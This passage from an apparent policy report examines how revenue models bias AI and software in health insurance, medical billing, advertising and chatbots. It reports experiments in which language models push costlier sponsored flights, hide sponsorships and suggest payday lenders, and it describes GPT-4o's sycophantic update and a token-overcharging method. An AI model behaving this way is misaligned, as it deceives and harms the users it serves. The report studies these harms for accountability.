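The insurance industry disputes the estimate. Buck's memo *MedPAC* (2026), written for the industry-backed Better Medicare Alliance, cites a CMS staff analysis that puts the excess at only 1.5 to 2 percent. But KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) points out that CMS staff applied the current payment formula to diagnoses from 2022. Since plans tend to record more diagnoses each year, an excess of 2 percent in 2022 is consistent with 4 percent in 2026.

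Insurers also vary widely around the average. In 2024, eight companies had scores more than 20 percent above the level in original Medicare, while 16 percent of members were in plans whose excess was smaller than CMS's cut. The same payment rule applies to all insurers, so the differences may come from how much each one cares about accuracy or how much it can spend looking for diagnoses.

### Software that searches medical records

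Insurers find many of the extra diagnoses through chart reviews, in which staff or software search a member's medical records for conditions that doctors didn't report. According to Gale (2025), 62 percent of Medicare Advantage members had a chart review record in 2022, and for 17 percent a review added a diagnosis that their doctors hadn't submitted. KFF's *Chart Reviews Increase Payments to Medicare Advantage Insurers* estimates that chart reviews led to $24 billion in extra payments in 2023.

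Some reviews use AI, but these figures don't separate the diagnoses that AI found from those that people found. They are evidence about the activity that insurers are now automating, but they don't measure the software's accuracy. A Senate report on UnitedHealth in January 2026 described a large workforce for capturing diagnoses that was "augmented by artificial intelligence", in the words of Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Used ‘Aggressive’ Medicare Strategy* (2026). UnitedHealth disputed the report's account of its practices and said its programmes comply with CMS's requirements, according to Healthcare Dive.

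A chart review can produce too many diagnoses even if the software reads every record correctly. Suppose a program finds 60 real conditions that doctors forgot to report and 40 reported conditions that the records don't support. If the insurer adds the 60 but doesn't remove the 40, all the remaining errors are extra diagnoses, even though tests of the program would find nothing wrong with it.

The US government has accused insurers of doing much the same. It alleges that Anthem's chart reviews failed to identify and remove inaccurate codes, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). A former finance director at UnitedHealth made a similar allegation in a lawsuit that began in 2011. In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente paid $556 million to settle allegations that they had submitted unsupported diagnoses, according to a sponsored article in Fierce Healthcare. None of these cases has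 produced a court finding that the insurer broke the law.

In 2026, the health department's inspector general issued guidance that lists AI-generated prompts as potentially abusive if they lead doctors to add diagnoses "that patients did not have", as quoted by the law firm Frier Levitt. The firm also warns that a chart review can't only add codes that bring in money while ignoring unsupported ones.

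How well such warnings work depends on the penalty. If an insurer only has to repay the $3,620 when an auditor rejects a diagnosis of vascular disease, it loses nothing by submitting the diagnosis. The False Claims Act allows the government to recover three times its loss when a company knowingly submits a false claim. A false diagnosis would then cost the insurer $10,860 if the government caught it, but the insurer would still profit on average if the chance of being caught was below one in three (ignoring the fixed penalties that courts can add).

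### Opposite errors at the same insurer

A Medicare Advantage plan profits most from members who have many recorded diseases and receive little care for them. The inspector general looked for such members. According to the American Hospital Association (2024), insurers received an estimated $7.5 billion for 2023 from diagnoses that appeared only in health risk assessments (questionnaires or visits that plans arrange) or in chart reviews linked to them. The inspector general found no other visits, tests, procedures or supplies for these diagnoses. UnitedHealth and Humana received more than $5.4 billion of this.

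The inspector general concluded that either the diagnoses were wrong or the members hadn't received the care they needed. A wrong diagnosis would be an over-provision error and missing care an under-provision error, and the insurer profits from both. There may also be more innocent explanations, such as conditions that needed no treatment that year or care that wasn't recorded. MedPAC has found that plans' records of the care they deliver are incomplete.

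UnitedHealth was criticized over both its refusals of care and its diagnoses within about three months. In October 2025, Blumenthal (2025) wrote to the company about its use of AI in decisions to refuse care, including the disputed decisions involving nH Predict. The report on its diagnoses came out in January 2026. Parker Poe's *OIG Guidance Warns Physician Practices of Compliance Risks* (2026) notes that the inspector general's 2026 guidance covers AI tools for both activities.

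This reversal is harder to explain without money than either pattern alone. If an insurer's doctors and software were simply cautious, we would expect them to diagnose too many diseases and approve too much treatment. If they were simply sceptical, we would expect too little of both. If payment shaped their errors, we would expect too many diagnoses and too little treatment. However, the evidence for the two patterns comes from different sources, and no one has measured both kinds of error for the same members.

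### Were the extra diagnoses real?

Insurers and their defenders reply that doctors in original Medicare record too few diagnoses, so plans may only be completing the record. MedPAC accepts that this explains part of the gap. Medicare can overpay a plan even when every diagnosis the plan adds is correct, because Medicare bases its payment formula on original Medicare's incomplete records.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 people have a disease that costs $3,000 a year to treat, and that doctors in original Medicare record it for only 10 of them. The other 90 people appear not to have it, but 10 of them do, which raises the average cost of this group by $333. The formula therefore pays $333 for everyone and another $2,667 for each recorded case. A plan that correctly records all 20 cases receives about $86,700 for 100 members whose treatment costs $60,000. Taxpayers overpay by nearly $27,000 even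 though every diagnosis is correct. MedPAC's $22 billion is an estimate of excess payment, so we can't convert it into a number of false diagnoses.

Laboratory results give a better idea of how ill people are. MedPAC describes a 2025 study by Oseran and colleagues that used laboratory data and medical records. It found that obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage than in original Medicare, though diabetes was. Yet Kronick and colleagues found that plans reported obesity 96 percent more often and moderate kidney disease 56 percent more often in the data that determine payment. The members weren't sicker in these respects, so the difference came from recording. But if original Medicare misses half of all cases, a plan could report nearly twice as many without inventing any.

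Dementia comes closer to the ideal test, in which only the payment changes. CMS stopped paying plans extra for dementia in 2014, partly because it feared they would exaggerate it, and started again in 2020. New dementia diagnoses in Medicare Advantage then rose by 11.5 percent relative to original Medicare, according to research quoted in *Grassley Report Details UnitedHealth’s Record of Appearing to Game the Medicare Advantage*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office. This is good evidence that plans look harder for a disease when they are paid extra for it. It doesn't show how many of the new diagnoses were wrong, and some may have been correct, since doctors often miss dementia.

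Audits compare diagnoses with patients' medical records. The inspector general concentrates on suspicious-looking diagnoses, such as an acute stroke that appears on one doctor's claim but on no hospital claim. Auditors have rejected nearly all of these stroke diagnoses, often because the patient had the stroke years before. WilmerHale's *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* (2025) describes one such audit and the continuing dispute over the auditors' methods. These audits show that serious errors occur, but their failure rates don't represent all diagnoses because the auditors chose the cases most likely to fail.

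CMS draws a broader sample of members each year. In 2024 it estimated that 5.6 percent of payments to Medicare Advantage plans, or about $19 billion, were improper, mainly because medical records did not support the diagnoses. MedPAC put the total difference in recording at 17 percent for 2023. The figures cover different years and measure different things, but they suggest that most of the extra diagnoses have some support in the records.

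A diagnosis can have support in the records and still be inflated if the insurer teaches doctors a loose definition. According to Grassley's office, UnitedHealth's guidance was for doctors to diagnose opioid dependence in patients who took prescribed opioids as directed and would have withdrawal symptoms if they stopped suddenly. UnitedHealth also taught that doctors could generally diagnose dementia from any two of four signs, such as memory problems and an abnormal result on a short test. The Alzheimer's Association recommends a full evaluation after a positive screening. An AI system that followed UnitedHealth's guidance perfectly would pass an audit against that guidance, so auditors have to check the definitions as well as the records.

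A CMS change will provide another test from 2027, when the agency will start ignoring diagnoses from chart reviews that aren't linked to a visit with a doctor or other provider. Patil and Graham report in *CMS Takes Aim at Upcoding* that CMS expected this to save over $7 billion in the first year. KFF found that unlinked reviews supplied only a third of the diagnoses that chart reviews added in 2022, and it warns that insurers may work harder to link reviews to visits. If diagnoses move from unlinked reviews to linked ones while members' health stays the same, that would be a clear sign that insurers are responding to the payment rules.

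### AI note-taking and doctors' bills

AI scribes listen to a doctor's conversation with a patient and write the notes. Some also suggest diagnoses and billing codes, according to a review by ASPE, an office of the US health department. Under fee-for-service, a doctor can charge more for a complex visit than for a simple one, and the notes have to justify the charge. Scribes save doctors time, so a practice has good reasons to buy one regardless of its effect on billing.

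The University of California, San Francisco studied 1,565 of its doctors between January 2023 and April 2025, 698 of whom started using a scribe. The output of those 698 rose 5.8 percent relative to the others, measured in the units Medicare uses to set doctors' fees. At Medicare's rates, the increase was worth $3,044 a year per doctor. They also saw 2.8 percent more patients, so more visits explain about half of the increase. The rest is from about 3 percent more billing per visit.

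Becker's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* reports that the researchers could not tell whether the additional billing came from extra services or from more accurate notes and codes. They found no rise in the share of bills that insurers refused. This is mildly reassuring, but an insurer that sees only the notes cannot easily detect exaggeration in them. The doctors were also not randomly assigned to use a scribe, and those who wanted one may have been planning to see more patients anyway.

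A larger study of more than 8,500 doctors at five academic centres, including UCSF, found a smaller gain. Doctors with scribes saw 1.7 percent more patients a week, which brought in about $167 a month per doctor, according to mHealthSpot's *AI scribes boost doctor income by at least $167 per month*. Income from extra visits isn't evidence of inflated bills, and the extra visits may have shortened patients' waits for an appointment.

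Trilliant Health, a data company, examined billing codes at six large health systems that had publicly adopted AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, visits at all six shifted toward codes for more complex care (HLTH, 2026). The rules for choosing these codes changed in 2021, so the whole shift can't be attributed to scribes without a careful comparison with other hospitals.

Allison Oakes, Trilliant's chief research officer, argued that because the increase was systematic, doctors had probably been charging too little before. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, she suggested incomplete notes and fear of prosecution as reasons. This is plausible, since tired doctors leave things out of their notes. But a scribe that exaggerated would also produce a systematic increase, so the increase alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

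Insurers and investors agreed in private that scribes were raising the intensity of billing, according to Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson Health Technology Institute (Advisory Board, 2026). One vendor advertises about $13,000 a year per clinician in "recovered" revenue, more than four times the gain at UCSF. Many insurers now look for unusual patterns of expensive visits and pay for them at one level lower, which costs the doctor about $50 a visit on average. If they do this to accurate bills too, they replace a bias toward overpayment with one toward underpayment.

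Scribes could make the dispute easier to resolve because they record visits. Independent reviewers could listen to a random sample, decide what the doctor should have charged and compare this with the bill. An accurate scribe should sometimes lower a charge, for instance when a doctor used to bill routinely for longer visits than took place. If nearly all of a practice's corrections raise charges, reviewers should check whether its doctors had in fact rarely overcharged.

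Researchers could also compare the same scribe under different payment rules. If payment explains the scribe's effects, visits should look more complex where doctors earn a fee for each visit, and more diseases should be recorded where doctors share in a Medicare Advantage plan's fixed payments. If the scribe only makes notes more complete, its effects should be similar under both rules.

### What happened with computer-aided mammography

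Computer-aided detection shows what can happen when a payer rewards the use of software before anyone knows how well it works. The software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. The FDA approved it in 1998, Medicare began paying extra for it in 2002, and within a decade American clinics used it for most screening mammograms. By then it cost more than $400 million a year.

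*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 43 clinics, seven of which introduced the software. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) covered more than 600,000 later mammograms. The table compares their results for sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared).

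| Study | Software | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues | Without | 80.4% | 90.2% | 4.15 |
| Fenton and colleagues | With | 84.0% | 87.2% | 4.20 |
| Lehman and colleagues | Without | 87.3% | 91.4% | 4.1 |
| Lehman and colleagues | With | 85.3% | 91.6% | 4.1 |

In the first study, about 30 more of every 1,000 healthy women had a false alarm, and biopsies rose by almost 20 percent. The small gain in sensitivity could have been due to chance. The second study found no extra false alarms, but still no benefit. By then, digital images had largely replaced film, and radiologists may have learned to ignore unhelpful marks.

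Medicare paid for using the software, not for each mark it made, so the payment gave developers no direct reason to make it oversensitive. Clinics earned fees from follow-up tests, but neither study compared clinics with different financial incentives. Medicare's payment explains the wide use of software that didn't help more convincingly than it explains the software's false alarms.

Modern screening AI performs much better. In the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 Swedish women, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading by two radiologists. False alarms rose only from 1.4 to 1.5 percent, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. But results from 2026 showed slightly fewer cancers appearing between screenings in the AI group, though that difference could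 be due to chance.

Clinics in Sweden's public screening programme don't depend on a fee for each suspicious finding. In the United States, Medicare now includes computer-aided detection in its standard payment for a mammogram, so a clinic earns nothing extra for using it. Some clinics charge women directly instead. RadNet, a chain of imaging centres, has offered an AI reading for about $40. The Swedish results show what good software can do, but an American clinic that also earns money from follow-up scans might choose a more sensitive setting.

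### An alert that a drug company paid for

Most of the evidence so far could have an innocent explanation, but one is much less likely in the case of Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company whose software stored patients' records and showed doctors alerts about treatment. In 2020 the company admitted taking an illegal payment to influence what doctors prescribed, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*.

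Practice Fusion asked an opioid manufacturer for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain. The manufacturer's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Both companies expected it to lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and Practice Fusion promoted it to the manufacturer as a good return on investment. The alert's nominal objective was to help doctors treat pain, but the payment made its effective objective to increase opioid prescriptions.

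The government also alleged that Practice Fusion made 13 similar arrangements with drug companies. It said companies helped choose the medical guidelines behind alerts, decided which patients would trigger them and sometimes wrote the text. Income can influence an AI system in the same ways, through its source of correct answers, its threshold and how it presents advice. Practice Fusion settled these allegations without admitting them, and no court has ruled on them.

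The drug companies paid the developer of the alerts, not the doctors who followed them, so looking only at how a doctor or clinic earns its income would have missed the source of the bias. A simple rule was enough, without sophisticated AI, because doctors believed they were getting neutral medical advice.

The case is stronger evidence of intent than of harm. Doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019, but they would have written some of them anyway, and the department did not say how many patients received opioids they didn't need. To estimate that number, researchers would have to compare similar patients whose doctors did and did not see the alert. Practice Fusion's agreement with prosecutors required it to publish documents about the scheme and to get an independent organisation's approval for any future sponsored alert before doctors saw it.

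## Do advertising, usage fees and pay-per-result contracts bias AI products?

Practice Fusion let drug companies pay to influence medical advice, and AI companies outside medicine now sell advertising to a far larger audience. They also charge fees per token (a short piece of text that a language model reads or writes), which work like fee-for-service in medicine, and flat subscription fees, which work like capitation.

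The table shows the error each revenue model can be expected to encourage, what counteracts it and how strong the evidence is. "Documented" means a company's own records or statements describe the error in a real product. "Experimental" means researchers produced it in a test, and "predicted" means it follows from the incentive but nobody has shown it.

| Revenue model | Error it should favour | What opposes it | Evidence |
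|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Letting scam ads run, recommending sponsors' products | Fines, users who leave, honest advertisers who complain | Documented for scam ads, experimental for recommendations |
| Engagement | Too much agreement and praise | Users who notice, tests before release | Documented, but the link to revenue is predicted |
| Fee per token | Counting or writing too many tokens | Competition, audits of bills | Experimental |
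| Flat subscription | Spending too little computing power on an answer | Cancellations | Predicted |
| Payment per resolved case | Counting unsolved problems as solved | Complaints, lost contracts | Counting rule documented, errors predicted |

### Meta's threshold for banning scammers

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses automated systems to estimate how likely it is that an advertiser is committing fraud. In November 2025, Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that Meta banned advertisers only if its systems put the chance of fraud at 95 percent or more (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Suspected scammers below that level could keep advertising, but at a higher price.

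At this threshold, Meta acted as if wrongly banning an honest advertiser were 19 times as bad as letting a scammer stay (0.95 divided by 0.05, as in the earlier calculation for the dental insurer). Suppose its systems accurately estimate that each of 1,000 advertisers has a 90 percent chance of being fraudulent. Meta would keep all 1,000 as customers, including 900 scammers. If the decision is whether to ban someone, each scammer it keeps is an under-provision error.

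Elkan's bank, which bears the loss from fraud, refuses a $1,000 card payment once the chance of fraud reaches about 4 percent. When a scam ad succeeds, a Facebook user loses the money and Meta keeps the advertiser's fee. The comparison is unfair to Meta in one respect, since a ban can ruin an honest small business, while a refused payment usually just annoys a shopper. Meta also charges suspected scammers higher prices. If this halved the harm that a scammer did, the ratio measured against the full harm would be 9.5 instead of 19.

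A high threshold alone therefore doesn't show that revenue influenced Meta, but other documents provide more direct evidence. According to one from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, or about $135 million for the first half of the year. According to another, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", so the limit was about 4 percent of that income. The team could have removed more than 4 percent of the ads if other advertisers had bought the empty space, but the limit also covered income lost when the team blocked honest advertisers by mistake.

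Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents gave a selective view and that the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also disputed Meta's internal estimate that scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. He called it "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but gave no corrected figure. Stone said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025. Meta did accept some lost revenue, since charging suspected scam advertisers higher prices slightly reduced its total ad revenue in tests.

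Meta's work in China showed that it could do more to stop banned ads. A dedicated team cut scams and other banned ads from 19 to 9 percent of Meta's Chinese revenue in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 percent. Stone said the team had always been temporary. In May 2025 Meta's staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of banned ads in a month, mostly through Chinese agencies with protection from automatic removal. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high".

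That exchange is unusually good evidence because it records money as the reason for a decision. It concerns only one set of accounts, though, and Stone said Meta later removed many dozens of them. Advertising income also doesn't lead every company to the same threshold. A consultancy that Meta hired found TikTok stricter with Chinese advertisers, and Google required thorough identity checks, although both also sell ads.

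Fines are supposed to counter the incentive to run scam ads. According to one document, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, less than it earned in two months from the legally riskier scam ads. OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025) classifies the case as an AI incident, partly because the systems' thresholds blocked too few ads.

### Assistants that work for a sponsor

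Besides showing ads, a chatbot can recommend a sponsor's product as its own advice. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 language models as booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged favouring those airlines but let the models choose. Each model could recommend a sponsored flight or a similar unsponsored one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

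In a second test, the customer had already chosen a flight from an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and the researchers recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative and whether it disclosed the sponsorship. In a third, the user was in serious financial trouble, and the model had instructions to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, if this was necessary for the user's benefit. The table gives results for five of the models.

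| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Mentioned a sponsored alternative without disclosing the sponsorship | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | Over 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | Over 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

(The middle column counts only the replies that mentioned a sponsored flight. The ranges cover richer and poorer users, and replies with and without step-by-step reasoning.)

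A model that does well on one test can do badly on another. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the five models to recommend the expensive flight and almost never suggested a payday lender, but it hardly ever disclosed a sponsorship. The researchers found no false statements about prices, times or stopovers in any model's replies, so checking those facts alone would not have revealed these problems.

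The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64 percent of users who seemed well-off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor. This difference would make sense if the models balance the user's loss against the company's gain, because the extra cost hurts a rich traveller less. But the size of the company's gain had a much less consistent effect. When Wu and colleagues varied the commission from 1 to 20 percent, many models' recommendations barely changed.

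This suggests that a deployer's income affects a chatbot through the deployer's instructions, without the chatbot having to factor in money or calculate a margin. Most models recommended the sponsor less often when told to serve only the customer. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini were exceptions. In all but one case, they recommended the sponsor much more often after new instructions about whom to serve, and their rates often exceeded 90 percent even when the instructions put the customer first. An honest deployer would have to test its instructions to discover this.

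In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. The models recommended the sponsored flight between 17 and 81 percent of the time, so the bias isn't peculiar to a few companies' products. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the average rate fell from 47 to 1 percent for the downloadable models and from 53 percent to zero for the OpenAI models. This defence works only if the user suspects a problem and the chatbot can see the cheaper flight.

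Maier and colleagues first measured one of these rates at 4.7 percent instead of roughly 65. The program that graded the replies had run out of space before reaching a verdict, so every reply was recorded as unclear. Small technical choices can therefore make a biased chatbot look harmless. The researchers got their payday-loan result, in which both OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, by searching the replies for certain words. This method could have counted a warning against such loans as a promotion, although their check of 30 replies suggested that this was rare.

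People sometimes follow a chatbot's sponsored advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using a search engine or a chatbot, with a random fifth of the books secretly sponsored. With a chatbot instructed to persuade, 61 percent chose a sponsored book, compared with 22 percent using search. A chatbot without those instructions had no such effect. Hidden ads may also be hard to spot, according to AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), which describes a test with 179 people.

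It is less clear whether the book buyers were worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that when Salvi and colleagues let people keep their book or take $1 instead, the groups' choices did not differ significantly. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they should have been as good as the others on average, whereas a real sponsor may be paying for attention because its product is expensive or hard to sell.

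### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced ads to ChatGPT in early 2026. By October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion in August.

ChatGPT does not work like the booking assistants in the experiments. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* lists "answer independence" as a company principle, meaning that ads don't influence answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that a language model interprets the conversation to help choose an ad, but that the ad system runs separately from the one that writes the reply. If the systems work as described, an advertiser can't buy a recommendation, and the rates that Wu and colleagues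 measured don't apply to ChatGPT.

Ad income could still have a slower effect, through OpenAI's choice of which model version to release. A version that draws people into more conversations about shopping would give the company more chances to show ads. This is a prediction. Researchers could ask the same shopping questions through the free service, which carries ads, and through an ad-free Plus subscription. Different answers would suggest bias. Matching answers would be weak reassurance if both services used the same model, because ad income could have influenced the choice of that model. Such tests need to use the products that people use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) notes that most research on AI shopping advice has relied on questions written by researchers and on developers' interfaces.

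### Approval and flattery

A company that benefits when people enjoy its chatbot and come back has a reason to make it agreeable. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. During training, a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

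An invented example shows how the weight given to user approval can make training favour flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 8. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer's combined score is 8 − 4w and the flattering one's is 6 + 2w. The honest answer scores higher when w is below one-third. Above that, training favours flattery, even though each signal still measures the same thing.

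OpenAI could have stopped the update. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and the company's other tests looked good. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Such feedback can miss the harm flattery does, because a flattered user gives a thumbs-up immediately and any harm comes later.

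This is evidence that training on approval can contribute to flattery, although OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It is not evidence that revenue caused the problem, since nobody paid OpenAI for each thumbs-up and ChatGPT did not yet carry ads. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the company as pursuing "immediate gratification", but a developer with no interest in profit could also have mistaken approval for quality. A company whose income grows with use does, however, have less reason to look for that mistake.

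OpenAI restored the earlier version and promised to test for flattery before each release. It also said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if users liked the model in trials. That rule would have stopped the April update only if managers had taken the testers' unease seriously. Independent measurements of flattery in later models would show whether the new process works. The number of updates OpenAI has delayed because of it would also help.

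### Charging by the token

Developers who build products on someone else's language model usually pay for each token. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". Because the customer sees only the text and the bill, the provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much.

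Competition could make this worse. Suppose a dishonest provider advertises a price 20 percent below its rival's and reports 25 percent more tokens than it used. It earns as much per answer as its rival (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and attracts customers who compare advertised prices.

Providers could reassure customers by publishing the probability of each token, which would expose an unlikely split. The researchers proved that finding the longest plausible split is computationally hard in general, but a dishonest provider doesn't need the longest one. The researchers wrote a simple program that splits some tokens further and checks whether the result is still plausible. In tests on 600 prompts, it raised the bill for one small model by up to 11.2 percent, which more than covered the cost of the check. With stricter limits on which tokens the model could choose, the gain fell to 1.8 percent and then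 to 0.28 percent. The method worked only at settings that make a model's writing more varied, which people often use for creative work.

The study shows that overcharging would be profitable and hard to detect, but not that any provider does it. It proposes charging by the character, since "Damascus" has eight characters however it is split into tokens. This removes the reason to misreport tokens, but a provider would still earn about twice as much from a 600-word answer as from a 300-word one.

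Some models also reason at length before they answer, and customers pay for this reasoning without seeing it. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite work by Sun and others on how to check whether a provider has padded the reasoning with extra tokens. Padding is the closest equivalent of an unnecessary medical test, but longer reasoning can also make an answer correct. To tell padding from useful reasoning, researchers would have to shorten the reasoning and see whether the answers got worse.

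### Flat subscriptions

A subscriber pays the same amount each month however many questions they ask. As under capitation, the company can therefore be expected to lean toward doing too little, by limiting use, giving shorter answers or sending questions to a cheaper model.

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 500 questions. A small model costs 1 cent per question and a large one 5 cents, and 50 of the questions need the large model. If the company sends exactly those 50 to the large model, answering all 500 costs $7 a month. If it sends only 20 of them, it spends $5.80 and gives 30 poor answers. The saving of $1.20 per subscriber is worthwhile unless more than about 8 percent of subscribers cancel as a result. That depends on whether they can recognise a poor answer, and people often ask chatbots about things they don't know.

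The error is a threshold that sends too few difficult questions to the large, expensive model. Using a cheaper model for the other questions is reasonable, since 450 of the 500 didn't need the expensive one. Existing research has concentrated on providers that charge for an expensive model and secretly run a cheap one. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite a method by Cai and others for auditing this. The audit would not detect a badly set threshold at a subscription company that openly chooses the model for each question, because the company never promised to use a particular model.

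This bias in subscriptions is therefore only a prediction. Some companies ration use openly. OpenAI, for example, lets people on its free service turn off ads if they accept fewer messages a day. Users can see such a limit and decide whether to accept it, which they can't do if a company quietly gives them a worse answer.

### What counts as a resolved case

Payment per result seems to solve these problems, because the seller earns nothing unless its product works. The software company Intercom, for example, charges businesses 99 cents for each case that its customer service chatbot, Fin, resolves. But it is difficult to decide which cases count as resolved.

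Intercom counts a case as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. It calls the second kind an "assumed resolution". Some descriptions of the price omit assumed resolutions. Stripe handles Intercom's billing, and its *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* states that businesses pay only when a customer confirms. Another Stripe page also includes customers who don't ask for more help.

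Suppose 1,000 customers contact a business: 400 confirm that Fin helped, 300 leave silently and 300 ask for a person. Intercom charges for the first two groups, which comes to $693 for 700 cases. If 100 of the silent customers gave up in frustration, one in seven of the paid cases was a failure. Improving Fin to solve those 100 problems would not earn Intercom more in the short run, because it already charges for them. It would earn more if fewer customers asked for a person, whether because Fin had helped them or because they had given up. An insurer likewise counts silence as success when it treats a refusal as correct because nobody appealed.

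The business that buys Fin should object to paying for failures, and it can cancel the contract if customers complain. But it also saves on staff when customers give up, so its incentives are mixed. Customers who can easily shop elsewhere have more protection than those trying to get a refund.

According to *Understanding Fin outcomes*, Intercom has since started billing for "outcomes", which can include collecting the details of a complex case and passing it to an employee. Under the old rule, Intercom earned nothing when Fin handed a customer over, so it had a financial reason to make Fin keep trying. The new rule weakens that reason, but it also means Intercom charges for some cases that Fin hasn't solved. On phone calls, Intercom doesn't charge if the caller asks for a person.

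My AskAI, a competitor of Intercom, argues in *Resolution-based pricing, explained* that sellers under such contracts decide what counts as resolved and that buyers often can't check. Its choice of examples deserves some suspicion because it competes with Intercom, but Intercom's own definition confirms that a customer's silence counts as success. It is unknown how often silent customers still have a problem, though a business could find out by contacting a random sample of them a few days later.

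## How far does evidence about doctors and insurers apply to AI?

The best evidence that payment biases decisions comes from studies of people and the organisations they run. Researchers have randomly assigned doctors to payment schemes and patients to health plans, but there seems to be no trial that randomly changed how the deployer of an AI system was paid. The claim that AI will show the same bias is therefore an inference, and it needs four premises:

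1. Payment changes people's decisions, mainly in borderline cases.
2. Deployers choose what a system predicts, where its threshold lies and which version to use partly by what each choice earns them.
3. Software has no concern for the patient beyond what people build into it.
4. Review by people does not cancel the resulting bias.

### People respond to payment

The studies of doctors and health plans support this well. In *Financial influences and the primacy of patient welfare*, people who work in German cancer care also described planning treatment around reimbursement. One said that some patients had to accept outpatient care when a hospital stay would have been better. Interviews can't show how often this happens.

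Evidence about doctors applies imperfectly to a company's software, though. A doctor who charges a fee often keeps some of the money, whereas a manager who sets an insurer's threshold may earn a salary and gain little from any single refusal. Evidence about health plans is more relevant because it concerns whole organisations. When Louisiana made private plans pay for their members' drugs, drug spending in those plans fell by a quarter, even though few of the plans' employees can have gained much personally.

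### Deployers choose what pays

CVS's "Maximize savings" setting and the revenue limit in Meta's documents are examples, though these companies may not be typical. But a deployer can get a similar result just by comparing versions in the usual way, without anyone discussing money.

Companies often run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a product to different users and keep the one that performs better. *TourMart* (2026), a study of AI travel agents, points out that these tests record whether the customer booked. If both lead to a booking, a message that steers someone to a worse trip with a higher commission looks the same in the results as one that finds a better trip.

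A clinic's chatbot could have the same problem. Suppose that out of every 100 users, version A leads 10 to book an appointment, all of whom need one, and version B leads those 10 and another 4 who don't need one to book. A clinic that earns a fee per visit and judges the chatbot by bookings will keep version B. A clinic that receives a fixed sum per patient and judges it by avoided visits will keep version A, and would prefer a version that books only 7 of the 10 who need an appointment.

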